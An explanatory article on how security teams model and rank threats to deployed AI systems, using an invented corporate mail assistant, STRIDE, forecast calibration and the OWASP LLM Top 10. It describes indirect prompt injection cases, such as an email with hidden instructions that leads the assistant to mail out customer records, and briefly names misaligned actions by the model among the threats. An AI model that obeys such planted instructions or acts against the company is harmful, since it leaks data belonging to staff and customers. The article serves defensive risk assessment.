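# How Enterprise Security Teams Estimate and Rank Threats to the AI Systems They Deploy

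## What a threat model is and what it means to calibrate one

Threat modeling is a structured way to work out what could go wrong with a computer system, who or what could cause it, and which threats matter most. The written result is a threat model. Microsoft documented its method in 1999 for products such as Windows and Exchange, and security engineers have since adapted it to cars, connected devices and industrial control systems. Companies now apply it to language models that read text from strangers, have access to internal data and act through tools.

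A team usually starts by diagramming the system and how data moves through it. It then lists threats and estimates each one's likelihood and impact, meaning how much would be lost. Next, it chooses controls, such as narrower permissions, and decides whether the company can accept the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with those controls in place. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* summarizes the process in four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the team did a good enough job.

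Accepting a risk is a normal response to a threat, but a company that does so needs some idea of how large the risk is. *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) ranks the possible responses: redesigning the system, applying a standard fix, inventing a new fix (with caution), and accepting the risk in line with policy.

### The mail assistant and its diagram

This example uses an invented company whose 2,000 staff share a mail assistant. The assistant is an agent, a language model that chooses and carries out actions through tools. When an employee asks it to deal with a complaint, it reads the employee's email and attachments, searches shared documents, looks up the customer, and then sends a reply or edits the customer's record. It cannot browse the web or run programs. The company rents the model from an outside supplier. The assistant works through a single service account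 that can open all 2,000 mailboxes. In the first design, nobody approves its messages or edits before they take effect.

```
outside correspondents           staff
     |             ^             |   ^
     | mail in     | mail out    |   | requests and answers
=====|=============|=============|===|=========== trust boundary
     v             |             v   |
[mailboxes] --> (        assistant        ) <--> [customer records]
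[documents] --> (                         ) ---> [activity log]
                           |   ^
                           |   | prompts and replies
===========================|===|================= trust boundary
                           v   |
                     supplier's model
```

This is a data flow diagram, the usual kind of drawing for threat modeling. Round brackets mark processes (running code), square brackets mark data stores, arrows mark data flows, and bare words mark external entities, which are people and systems the designers do not control. Shostack defines a trust boundary as a place where the two sides operate at different privilege levels. Staff are outside the upper boundary, even though they work for the company, because each of them may open only one mailbox while the service account may open all of them.

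Boundaries help a team decide where to look for threats, but they can also give it false confidence. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a study of a healthcare assistant, defines eight zones, treats every flow between zones as a possible attack path and assumes that flows within a zone are secure. That assumption would fail for the mail assistant. A stranger's email crosses the boundary once, when it enters the mailbox. If the assistant opens it a week later, the diagram shows an internal flow, even though a stranger wrote the text the assistant is reading.

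### STRIDE

Many teams use STRIDE to get from a drawing to a list of threats. *The Threats To Our Products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999) sorts threats to Microsoft's software into six classes whose initials form the name. *STRIDE chart* (Shostack, 2007) pairs each class with the property it violates. The examples here come from the mail assistant.

| Class | Property violated | Example |
|---|---|---|
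| Spoofing | Authentication | An outsider forges a message from the finance director |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone alters a customer's bank details |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | An employee denies requesting an email, and the log names only the service account |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A summary for one employee includes a colleague's private mail |
| Denial of service | Availability | Thousands of huge attachments tie up the assistant |
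| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | An outsider gets the assistant to use permissions that only staff should command |

The STRIDE classes that apply to an element depend on its type. According to Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling?*, a process is open to all six classes, a data store to all except spoofing and elevation of privilege, a data flow only to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and an external entity only to spoofing and repudiation. The small drawing above has one process, four stores, eleven flows and three external entities, which gives 61 combinations to consider. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a real system that processes customers' emails and writes market reports. It has 10 processes, 7 stores, 27 flows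 and 2 external entities, which gives 173 combinations by the same rule. *TRACE* (2026), which compares existing threat modeling methods and proposes its own, lists this rapid growth in combinations as a known weakness of STRIDE, along with the lack of any built-in ranking.

### Why a language model strains the method

Ordinary software can keep instructions apart from data. For example, a database that receives a properly parameterized query will never execute a customer's input as a command. But a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C concludes that prompt injection, which exploits this weakness, may never have a complete fix as SQL injection does.

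The attack is prompt injection, which uses text to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker can type the text into the system (direct injection) or hide it in material that the model will read later (indirect injection). David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains an invisible instruction for the recruiter's software to approve the candidate. The mail assistant is exposed to indirect injection by design, because anyone with an employee's address can send text that it will read.

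The same input can also produce different outputs on different runs, so passing a test once proves little. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* advises teams to consider ranges of behavior that include rare, severe failures. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) similarly objects that the established methods were developed around deterministic software. Microsoft's older guidance held that the threats against a given design are static, but the supplier of a rented model can replace it without changing the system diagram. The replacement may change how likely the threats are even if the list of threats stays the same, which is a good reason to follow the advice of ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security managers, to review a threat model after model updates.

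An injected email turns the assistant into what has long been called a confused deputy, a trusted program tricked into using its authority for someone else. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write in its home directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it, even though the user had no right to change that file. Hardy concluded that the compiler drew authority from two sources and had no way to keep them apart. His remedy was to make each file reference carry its own permission, so that users could pass on only the access they already had.

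That remedy needs a program that can identify whose authority it is using at each step. A language model cannot do this reliably, so David C calls it "inherently confusable". He recommends limits outside the model and favors a rule that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. The rule is sound for the mail assistant, but an assistant that loses access to customer records whenever it reads a customer's email cannot do much of the work the company bought it for.

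STRIDE can accommodate prompt injection, though analysts may disagree about where. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) classifies it as tampering, at the point where software assembles the prompt. It could also be elevation of privilege, the class in which Kohnfelder and Garg's 1999 memo listed untrusted data running as code in a trusted process. The choice matters little if the threat gets onto the list. STRIDE is worse at handling harm through legitimate access because, as *TRACE* points out, its classes don't specify who the actor is or whether the action was authorized. The 1999 memo put privilege misuse and the "rogue administrator" in a section separate from the basic threats, as problems that software alone could not solve. Newer lists fill part of that gap for AI systems, including the attack catalog MITRE ATLAS and lists from the software-security group OWASP and the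 US standards agency NIST.

### Four threats to the mail assistant

Data exfiltration means moving protected data to someone not entitled to it. Exfiltration by injected email comes first because the attacker needs only an email account. The attacker sends an employee a message containing hidden instructions. When the employee asks the AI assistant to summarize the morning's mail, the assistant reads the instructions, collects customer records and emails them out. Each step uses a flow that the designers intended.

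The other three are forms of agent misuse, meaning harm done through an agent's legitimate access. The categories overlap, because an attacker who steers the assistant by injection also misuses it. An employee may misuse the assistant, for instance by asking it for a manager's correspondence, or for the whole customer list in the week before joining a competitor. The assistant may make a mistake, such as sending a contract to the wrong person. This is a threat even without an adversary under Kohnfelder and Garg's definition, which covers any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", with an undesirable effect. The model may also take a misaligned action, in pursuit of aims that neither the supplier nor the company intended.

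All four could end with the same customer list sent to the same wrong inbox, and a single control, such as a block on attachments to outside addresses, might reduce all of them. Their likelihoods need separate estimates because they depend on different facts: how many attackers try and how often the model complies; how staff behave; how often the model errs on routine work; and what behavior its training has produced. The blast radius, meaning everything the assistant could read, change or send if it acted against the company's interest, is nearly the same in each case because the assistant uses the same service account.

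### Calibration and the Brier score

A threat model is calibrated when its stated likelihoods and losses match what then happens. Events given a 10% likelihood, for example, should occur about one time in ten. Shostack criticized DREAD, a scoring scheme once attached to Microsoft's method, for adding numbers without defining their scales, which made a judgment look like a calculation. A team can fill in a likelihood for every threat this way and learn nothing, because it has no way to find out that a score of 7 was wrong. It can check a forecast such as "a 10% chance of at least one such event this year" against what happens, at least when the forecast is grouped with others.

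Suppose a security team estimates the chances of ten events in the coming year, giving six of them a 10% chance and four a 50% chance. By December, two of the 50% events have happened and none of the other eight have. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Each 10% forecast scores 0.01, and each 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not its event happened. The average is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.25) / 10 = 0.106. A perfect score is 0, and a team that answered "50%" to everything would get 0.25.

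If one of the 10% events happens, its score goes from 0.01 to 0.81 and the team's average rises to 0.186, with no change in the quality of the team's judgment. Even if all six 10% estimates were exactly right and the events were independent, at least one of the six would happen in 47% of years. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) shows by simulation that even perfect probabilities can score badly by chance when there are few forecasts. Ten forecasts are therefore far too few to certify anyone as well calibrated, though they are enough for practice.

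Brier devised the score for the US Weather Bureau so that forecasters could not gain by stating a probability they did not believe (*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, 1950). His version runs from 0 to 2, rather than from 0 to 1 as above, because it counts the error on both "rain" and "no rain". He also compared forecast with observed frequencies over 85 rain forecasts and concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale. A security team can adjust its own scale in the same way once it has enough cases.

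A forecast can be well calibrated without being useful. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't show who is more likely to win. Another forecaster gives 10% to each of five favorites, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the rest. This forecast is less well calibrated but more useful, and it has a better Brier score (about 0.0085 against 0.0099, where lower is better). Similarly, a register that rates every threat at the company's average may be accurate overall, but it doesn't help the security team decide what to fix first.

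### Cautious estimates and rare disasters

Many risk assessors prefer to err on the high side. Nichols and Zeckhauser, in *The Perils of Prudence*, examined that habit in American regulation of cancer risks and found that the exaggeration compounds. If an estimate is the product of five independent factors and the assessor doubles each for safety, the result is 32 times too high. Exaggeration preserves the order of risks if it is uniform, but it seldom is. If the assessor doubles five factors for one threat and two for another, the first estimate is 32 times too high and the second 4 times, so the first threat can rank higher even when the second is several times larger.

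Companies have a fair case for caution when a loss would be irreversible. That caution belongs in the decision, where a company can choose to spend more than the expected loss would justify and say so. If someone adds it to the estimate instead, people who use the estimate later can't tell how much of the number is based on evidence.

Calibration matters most for rare, severe events, which are also where a team is least able to check it. *Radar Maxima* (2025), a paper on forecasting heavy rain, observes that a single outcome cannot show whether a probability was right or wrong; that takes many cases, and rare events do not provide them. Suppose one analyst estimates the chance of a major leak at 1% a year and another at 5%. The chance of ten years without a leak is about 90% if the first analyst is right and 60% if the second is. Ten years without a leak would therefore barely help the team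 tell which estimate is right, and no company will run the same model for that long.

Judging analysts only after a disaster, by who predicted it, is a poor test of calibration. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 cases and compared an ideal forecast with one deliberately biased upward. Over all cases, the biased forecast had about four times the average error (2.51 against 0.64), but on the largest 5% of outcomes it had the lower error (1.16 against 1.35). For the same reason, an analyst who rated every threat critical will look wise after a breach.

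Disasters are rare, so the usual way to estimate the chance of one is to break it into steps that happen often enough to count. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety, which assigned probabilities to component failures and combined them into the chance of a catastrophe. For the injected email, a team could count how often hostile messages arrive, test how often the model follows them, and test how often the data would get out. But the reactor engineers could list most failure modes in advance, and Jackson and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this for language models in open-ended settings. The steps may also depend on one another, because an attacker who finds wording that works will send it again.

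## How practitioners find threats and decide which ones matter

According to NCSC-NL (2025), a report from the Dutch national cybersecurity center, threat modeling (working out what could go wrong with a system) is considered best practice, but little research examines where, how and how often teams do it. One of the few such studies, *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues, 2024), draws on interviews with 13 practitioners at seven large organizations. For systems built on language models, the best evidence comes from three studies published in 2026, one comparing methods at a small firm and two based on interviews. These three studies involved 67 practitioners in total, and none followed a team through a whole threat model.

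Surveys reach more organizations but are harder to interpret. IriusRisk's *2024-2025 State of Threat Modeling Report* draws on more than 60 organizations. IriusRisk sells threat modeling software but credits the report to two members of the threat modeling community. According to the blog Shostack + Friends, 88% of respondents chose STRIDE as part of their company's strategy. People who answer a survey about threat modeling probably do more of it than their peers, so the figure is weak evidence about companies in general.

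Surveys of executives' fears deserve more suspicion, especially when the publisher sells products that address those fears. A white paper on Microsoft Tech Community repeats a 2024 figure that 80% of business leaders call data leakage their top concern about adopting AI, and Microsoft sells data protection software. Without the wording of the question, a reader can't tell whether those leaders named leakage themselves or chose it from a list. Even a well-run survey of this kind measures worry, which is a poor guide to how often leaks happen.

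### Three methods applied to one email system

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues compared three threat modeling methods on the email and market-report system mentioned earlier, which belongs to a small firm. Three of its 10 processes use a language model. The researchers searched the literature in June 2025, narrowed 337 candidate papers to 8, and picked three methods meant for generative AI:

- The AI-as-a-Service framework groups a system's assets into data, model, environment and process. It lists STRIDE threats for each group and adds attacks known from older machine learning research, such as copying a model or inferring what data trained it.
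- ADMIn starts from the attacker and asks what could happen to the dataset, the model and the inputs.
- ThreatFinderAI is a software tool. The analyst draws a diagram that includes AI-specific assets such as prompts, and the tool suggests threats from outside catalogs, including MITRE ATLAS.

The researchers applied each method themselves and matched the threats they found to the ten threat categories in the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications. One category, weaknesses in vector databases, did not apply to this system. The results for the other nine are below.

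| OWASP category | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Missed | Found | Found |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Found | Found | Found |
| Data and model poisoning | Found | Found | Found |
| Unbounded consumption (overloading the model or running up its costs) | Found | Found | Found |
| Supply chain | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Improper output handling (other software trusts the model's output unchecked) | Missed | Missed | Missed |
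| Excessive agency (the model can do more than its task requires) | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| System prompt leakage | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Misinformation | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The AI-as-a-Service framework missed prompt injection in a system whose main job is to read email from outsiders. This result depends partly on classification, because the researchers left a category blank when the match was unclear. The framework does include "evasion", in which an attacker manipulates outside inputs to change how a model behaves. An analyst might have connected evasion to an email that gives the model instructions, but nothing in the framework suggests that connection.

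The gaps that all three methods share would be more serious in a threat model of the mail assistant. A team could follow any of the methods carefully and still leave out excessive agency, improper output handling and the supply chain. Excessive agency covers a service account that can open 2,000 mailboxes when an employee's request concerns one. Improper output handling covers an edit to a customer's record that takes effect unchecked, and the supply chain includes the rented model.

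The comparison is a limited test of the methods. Security practitioners compiled OWASP's list, so a high score means agreement with other practitioners. A method that found a real threat outside the ten categories would get no credit for it. Nobody attacked the system to see which threats were real. The study covers only one system, and other researchers might have matched the threats to categories differently.

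Seven of the firm's developers then rated the methods on seven dimensions, such as effectiveness and effort, using a six-point scale. ThreatFinderAI came first on every dimension. However, the developers had only read a report about the methods, not applied them. That report included the OWASP comparison, so they had already seen results on how well each method found AI threats before they rated this themselves. The researchers acknowledge that the ratings are first impressions.

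In their comments, the developers named prompt injection, data poisoning and disclosure of sensitive information as the most valuable entries on the lists, and one called prompt injection "a real eye-opener". Even an incomplete list is worth having if prompt injection can surprise someone who builds an email-reading system. To use such a method regularly, the developers wanted templates, short training sessions, clear ownership and integration with their work-tracking software.

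### How developers and security staff rank risks

In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), Lee, He and colleagues interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams who had worked on reducing risks in AI agents. Each developer first marked which risks from a catalog were relevant to their product. The researchers then picked five of those risks at random and asked the developer to rank them and explain the order. The study shows how developers rank risks, but not which risk they consider worst overall, because they ranked different sets.

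The developers ranked risks mainly by their consequences for the product. Fourteen prioritized risks that would make the agent do its task badly, 13 risks that would put users off, 12 serious failures after release, 11 breaches of regulation, and 9 risks that mattered to clients or current business goals. They judged likelihood mainly by their confidence in the technology. For example, one developer gave a low rank to the risk that the agent would invent tool calls, saying that the team's agents "don't hallucinate anymore, especially with the larger models".

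Some developers also ranked a risk higher when nobody knew how to fix it, and lower when the fix looked easy. This is a reasonable way to judge how much risk will remain, but a poor way to decide what to work on first. A small risk with an easy fix may deserve attention before a large one with no known fix. For example, the mail assistant's team should not give blocking outside attachments a lower priority just because the block would be quick to set up.

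Fixes also compete with a product team's other work. Twenty-two of the 35 developers said that controls added engineering costs, and 12 said that controls could make the agent less capable. Ten had trouble assessing the risks, often because they had no reliable examples of right and wrong behavior to test against. Lee and colleagues recruited people at one company who already worked on these problems, so developers elsewhere may be less aware of the risks. The findings also rely on the developers' own accounts of their work.

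Security staff worry about different things, at least when they are the ones using the model. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people from security operations centers, the teams that watch an organization's systems for attacks. The participants came from 17 organizations, and each sketched a way of using a language model in their work. The researchers then asked them to assess the impact and likelihood of five risks:

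- hallucination, or made-up information;
- bias in the model's output;
- model drift, in which performance declines as conditions change;
- over-reliance on the model by staff;
- leakage of sensitive data.

Participants gave over-reliance the highest rating in almost every interview. They feared that an analyst would trust a wrong answer and miss a real attack, which does far more harm than a false alarm. They also rated the impact of data leakage as high, but almost all considered it easy to prevent by running the model on the organization's own machines. Yet 19 of the 25 said their centers used commercial cloud services. Nearly all brought up retrieval-augmented generation, which supplies a model with relevant documents so that it invents less, but only one mentioned using it in practice.

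This gap can lead a team to underestimate residual risk if it rates a threat as low because a good control exists, but the control isn't running. The mail assistant's team could make this mistake by counting human approval of outgoing messages, which the first design lacks.

Thurner and colleagues recorded perceptions, mostly from Western Europeans who had volunteered to talk about language models. The researchers warn that presenting participants with five risks may have made those risks seem more important. Because participants were judging tools for their own use, their ranking may not apply to an assistant that serves a whole company.

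### What Microsoft advises

Microsoft deploys AI on a very large scale and publishes advice on how to assess it. The company sells AI and security products and provides no trial results with the advice, but the advice is specific enough to examine.

Microsoft tells teams to begin with what they need to protect, including intangible assets such as users' trust and the integrity of an agent's actions. They should then map how the system actually works, including how the software assembles each prompt and where a human must approve an action. Next they consider both attackers and accidents. By default, they should treat any point where outside data can influence prompts, memory or actions as high-risk. Teams should also write down what the system must never do. For the mail assistant, one such rule might be never to send the customer list outside the company.

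Microsoft's *Applying security fundamentals to AI*, which advises security chiefs, sorts what can go wrong into attacks on the system, malfunctions and deliberate misuse. It recommends giving each agent its own identity and only the access its job requires. The mail assistant's service account does not meet this standard. It also suggests using an ordinary employee's account to ask Microsoft's Copilot assistant about a confidential project that the employee shouldn't be able to see. If Copilot finds anything, the company's permissions are too loose. A team that repeats this check every week gets some evidence about possible misuse by employees instead of having to guess.

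In *How to deploy AI safely*, Zunger, Microsoft's deputy security chief for AI, asks what would happen if "a room full of well-intentioned but inexperienced new hires" replaced the AI. This thought experiment is a good way to find the points where someone senior should check the work, because most managers know when they would want a new employee to stop and ask.

The comparison is less helpful for estimating how often things will go wrong. New hires make different mistakes from one another, whereas wording that fools the mail assistant in one mailbox may fool it in many others. A new hire would also probably find it odd for a stranger to email asking for all the customer records. The thought experiment also leaves out misaligned models, because it assumes good intentions.

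Microsoft's most debatable advice is to prioritize threats by impact alone, whereas risk managers commonly multiply likelihood by impact. Microsoft argues that the usual method fails at large scale, because something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a global product. It recommends using likelihood to choose the response, with automated controls for frequent failures and perhaps human review and escalation for rare but severe ones.

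The example shows why likelihood needs to be measured in the right unit. Suppose each of the mail assistant's 2,000 users makes ten requests a day on 250 working days a year. That is 5 million requests, so a one-in-a-million failure would happen about five times a year. Multiplying five failures a year by the loss from each gives a sensible estimate of the annual loss. The error comes from treating "one in a million" as the chance of any failure in a year.

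Microsoft's case is stronger when likelihood is only a guess, because a team under pressure to launch can always guess low. But ranking by impact alone would barely separate the mail assistant's four threats, which have nearly the same blast radius. To choose among them, the team has to estimate how likely each one is.

### Sources of bias

The 2026 studies show several ways bias could arise in practitioners' judgments, and an earlier experiment supports one of them. The 2026 studies can't measure bias directly because they did not compare those judgments with a correct answer.

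People tend to look for threats they already know. Nine of the developers who spoke to Lee and colleagues said agents were too new for their organizations to have established guidance or expertise. These developers relied on their own judgment and their experience with other kinds of AI. In the interviews by Thurner and colleagues, one security chief played down model drift, saying attacks had stayed largely the same for five to ten years. Such experience is useful until an AI system changes what an attacker can do. A team that knows phishing well will look for emails that fool employees, but may overlook an email that targets the AI system directly and works without any employee reading it.

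Vivid demonstrations can have the opposite effect. Several of the security staff cited demonstrations of prompt injection and data poisoning, and one warned that an attacker could take over a model completely. A demonstration shows that an attack can work, but not how often attackers will try it or succeed.

The detail in a good demonstration may inflate estimates of how likely a threat is. *Bias and noise in security risk assessments* (de Wit, Pieters and van Gelder, 2023) describes an experiment that gave security professionals realistic cases with more or less detail and asked how likely each event was. A customer list leak caused by instructions hidden in a supplier's invoice can't be more likely than a customer list leak from any cause, but people often judge the more detailed event to be more likely, an error called the conjunction fallacy. The professionals showed clear signs of this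 error, along with overconfidence. They were a convenience sample and were not asked about AI agents, but there is no obvious reason why a story about an agent would be less persuasive.

A checklist affects which threats get rated. Thurner and colleagues left prompt injection off their list of five because they wanted the list to cover consequences rather than attack techniques. Participants kept raising it anyway, but it was never rated, so its rank can't be compared with that of over-reliance, which came first among the five. The catalog that Lee and colleagues used did not fully cover three of the developers' concerns: agents that break their own rules, errors that build up across steps, and delays that build up in the same way. In both studies, people named these threats because an interviewer let them talk freely. A form with fixed rows doesn't allow that, so a team should ask what is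 missing before it starts scoring.

Who owns a risk affects whether anyone acts on it. Fifteen of the 35 IBM developers described risks that lay in another team's component or outside what they saw as their job. One said regulatory problems were "not really my concern". Another relied on a tool with a known vulnerability, which the team responsible for the tool did not consider a priority. In the security centers, an engineer feared that a biased model would miss rare, sophisticated attacks but felt that only the model's supplier could do anything about it. Zunger warns of disaster when the security and privacy teams each call a problem the other's and neither deals with it.

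If the mail assistant leaks customer records, it may be unclear whether the cause lies with the supplier's model, the email system, the service account's permissions or the team that maintains the records. Ownership should determine who fixes the problem, but it shouldn't change anyone's estimate of the problem's size. The interviews show that unclear ownership delays fixes, but they can't show whether it also leads people to underestimate the risk.

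### Whether practitioners' estimates are accurate

There is very little evidence on whether security practitioners' numerical estimates are accurate, and almost none for the AI systems that companies deploy. The most direct test, *Success Rate of Remote Code Execution Attacks* (Holm, Sommestad and colleagues, 2012), is old and surveyed only 15 participants in a cyber defense exercise. Each participant estimated the chance that an attacker could run code on a defended machine in eight scenarios. The scenarios varied in whether a common memory protection was on, whether the attacker had a legitimate user's access, and how severe the exploited flaw was.

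The researchers then watched the attacks in the exercise and concluded that the experts' estimates were "fairly inaccurate". Giving more weight to the more expert participants seemed to help. But only one of the eight scenarios occurred in a form the researchers could observe, so the study is weak evidence even about the attacks it covered.

Professional experience may improve threat assessments less than companies expect. *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (2018) found that people with security knowledge scored software vulnerabilities more accurately on CVSS, a standard severity scale, than people without that knowledge, but working professionals did not do significantly better than security students. However, the study tested judgments of severity, not likelihood, and professionals may have an advantage on systems they know well.

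Other studies measure whether experts agree, which is easier than finding out whether they are right. In a workshop described in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), two groups estimated probabilities for the same scenario of AI-assisted cybercrime. They disagreed about what a model's results on difficult hacking puzzles meant outside the test. One group thought this skill would give criminals a significant advantage, so it gave higher probabilities.

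The participants also asked many questions about the scenario, and the study concludes that such scenarios need a lot of detail. A team should specify what counts as the event, such as how many customer records must leave the company and over what period. It should leave out a vivid account of how the attacker did it, since that kind of detail inflates estimates, unless it wants the likelihood of that route alone.

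*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) asked experts how much AI would increase various parts of the risk from cyberattacks. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the size of the damage, than about probabilities. This is partly to be expected, since probabilities, unlike losses, can't exceed 1. Still, it suggests that a team that debates likelihood at length but estimates the loss quickly may be neglecting the less certain number.

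Some experts made simple errors. One seems to have ignored the baseline figure and gave an estimate a third as large. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability, even though more capable AI should make a bigger difference. A colleague could catch either mistake when the estimate is made, without waiting for an attack.

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of overconfidence in national security, gives a sense of what a serious test would involve. It uses more than 60,000 judgments by nearly 2,000 officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. Companies would struggle to collect similar data on cyberattacks. Holm and colleagues point out that most companies don't want to disclose incidents, and that it is almost impossible to be sure that no unauthorized person has read a confidential file.

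Current practice does little to fill the gap. Jedrzejewski and colleagues found no agreed benchmark for judging the quality of a threat model. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* measures success partly by whether a team identifies risks early, limits high-impact actions and detects misuse through its logs. These are worth tracking, but a team could do well on all of them even if its likelihood estimates were wrong by a factor of ten.

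A team can at least measure how much its members disagree. Zunger recommends sending some of an AI system's decisions to several reviewers and monitoring how often they agree. A team can check its threat estimates the same way if each member writes down an estimate before the meeting. Agreement would not prove the estimates right, since colleagues may share blind spots. But if one person expects the mail assistant to leak customer records every year and another expects it once in fifty years, the company needs to know that before it averages their estimates.

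## What OWASP, MITRE ATLAS and NIST contribute to an estimate, and where they mislead

A team whose members disagree that widely may turn to OWASP's ranked list of risks, MITRE's catalog of attack techniques or several documents from NIST to settle the matter. These sources can all help a team notice threats it would have missed, but none provides a likelihood for a particular company's system. OWASP's ranks and MITRE's evidence grades are easy to mistake for likelihoods, and a team that has worked through NIST's guidance may wrongly assume that its own numbers are sound.

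### OWASP's list

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of the main risks in various kinds of software. On August 3, 2026, it released the third edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications (OWASP, 2026), which is written for developers, architects and security teams and had hundreds of security specialists as contributors. The comparison of threat modeling methods described earlier used the categories of the 2025 edition. Most of these keep their names in the new edition, but several rank much higher or lower, as Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) records. The examples below come from the mail assistant.

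| 2026 rank | 2025 rank | Category | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | A stranger's email tells the assistant to send out customer records |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | A summary for one employee includes a colleague's private mail |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The service account can open 2,000 mailboxes for a request that concerns one |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | The rented model comes with a flaw the company can't see |
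| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Someone tampers with the data that trained the model |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | A flood of long emails runs up the company's bill for the model |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | The assistant promises a customer a refund that company policy doesn't allow |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | A correspondent gets the assistant to reveal its instructions and tools |
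| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | A document search returns files the employee may not see |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | An edit to a customer's record takes effect unchecked |

The ten entries in OWASP's list are different kinds of thing. Prompt injection is a cause, sensitive information disclosure is a consequence, and excessive agency is a condition that makes other failures worse. An injected email that got a mail assistant to send out customer records would involve all three, and arguably improper output handling too, since the surrounding software would have acted on the model's output without checking it. A team that copies the ten entries into its risk register and gives each a likelihood may therefore count the same event three or four times.

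### The vote and the incident records

Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgment. For 2026 the project kept a practitioner vote but also collected 7,714 records of incidents involving language models, of which 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to classify. According to Invicti, which sells application security tools and quotes the list at length, the vote carries three quarters of the weight and the incident data one quarter.

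The vote and the incident data agreed closely on sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. They disagreed sharply on prompt injection, which came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. Misinformation finished seventh because voters put it near the bottom while the incident data put it near the top.

The published weights don't fully explain this order. If the project had averaged ranks using those weights, an entry that came first in the vote and eleventh in the incident data would score 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, and would finish behind an entry that came second in both, which would score 2. Prompt injection could still have come first if the project averaged scores instead of ranks and the vote was lopsided, or if people decided that the incident count was misleading. Invicti gives OWASP's explanation for the low count as the main reason the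 entry kept its place, which suggests the second explanation. If so, how much weight the top rank deserves depends on whether OWASP's explanation is true.

### Testing the "defense effect"

OWASP attributes the low number of public prompt injection incidents to a "defense effect". Its list says security teams work so hard to stop these attacks that "fewer clean exploits reach a public database", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. On this view, the public count understates the risk companies are defending against. Invicti goes further and says low incident counts mean the defenses are working.

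The reasoning is sound in principle. A town with few measles cases because it vaccinates its children should not stop vaccinating them. But health officials can check that vaccination is the cause by comparing vaccinated towns with unvaccinated ones. A similar check for AI systems would compare companies with strong and weak defenses, or count the attacks that defenses stopped. Public incident databases rarely include the data for either, so OWASP's records can't show that defenses caused the low count.

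The argument is also hard to disprove. If a high incident count is evidence that prompt injection is dangerous, and a low count is evidence that teams are working hard to prevent it, then no count could lower its rank. Anyone who relies on the defense effect should first state what result would count against it.

This explanation is also in some tension with OWASP's advice that designers should assume attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions. David C likewise doubts that prompt injection will ever have a complete fix. If defenses are keeping the count down, they are probably limits around the model, such as narrow permissions. The mail assistant's first design has hardly any of those limits, and other companies' spending doesn't protect it.

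Under-reporting is one of at least three other possible explanations for the low count. A vulnerability database usually records flaws in products, whether or not an attacker has used them, and a company whose internal assistant obeys a hostile email may have no product flaw to register. As Holm and colleagues noted, companies also seldom want to disclose incidents and can rarely rule one out. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes a May 2026 meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry and universities, and lists evidence collection and the sharing of incident information among the areas for future work. However, under-reporting affects every category, so it could explain the gap only if prompt injection goes unreported more often than other failures. That is plausible, since customers can see a wrong answer they receive, while attackers try to hide their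 instructions.

Misclassification is another possible explanation. Infosecurity Magazine describes prompt injection as a way to cause other harms, including disclosure of sensitive information. If an assistant leaks customer records, an analyst could reasonably file the report under disclosure, and the report may not mention how the leak began. If 100 incidents started with an injection and analysts filed 80 of them by outcome, prompt injection would appear to have caused only 20.

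The mix of sources could distort the count in a similar way. According to Cyber Security News, the records came from repositories of AI harms as well as vulnerability databases. Harm repositories collect cases in which an AI system misled or hurt someone, and many of those cases involve no attacker. Including them would push misinformation up the list even if the incidents inside companies hadn't changed.

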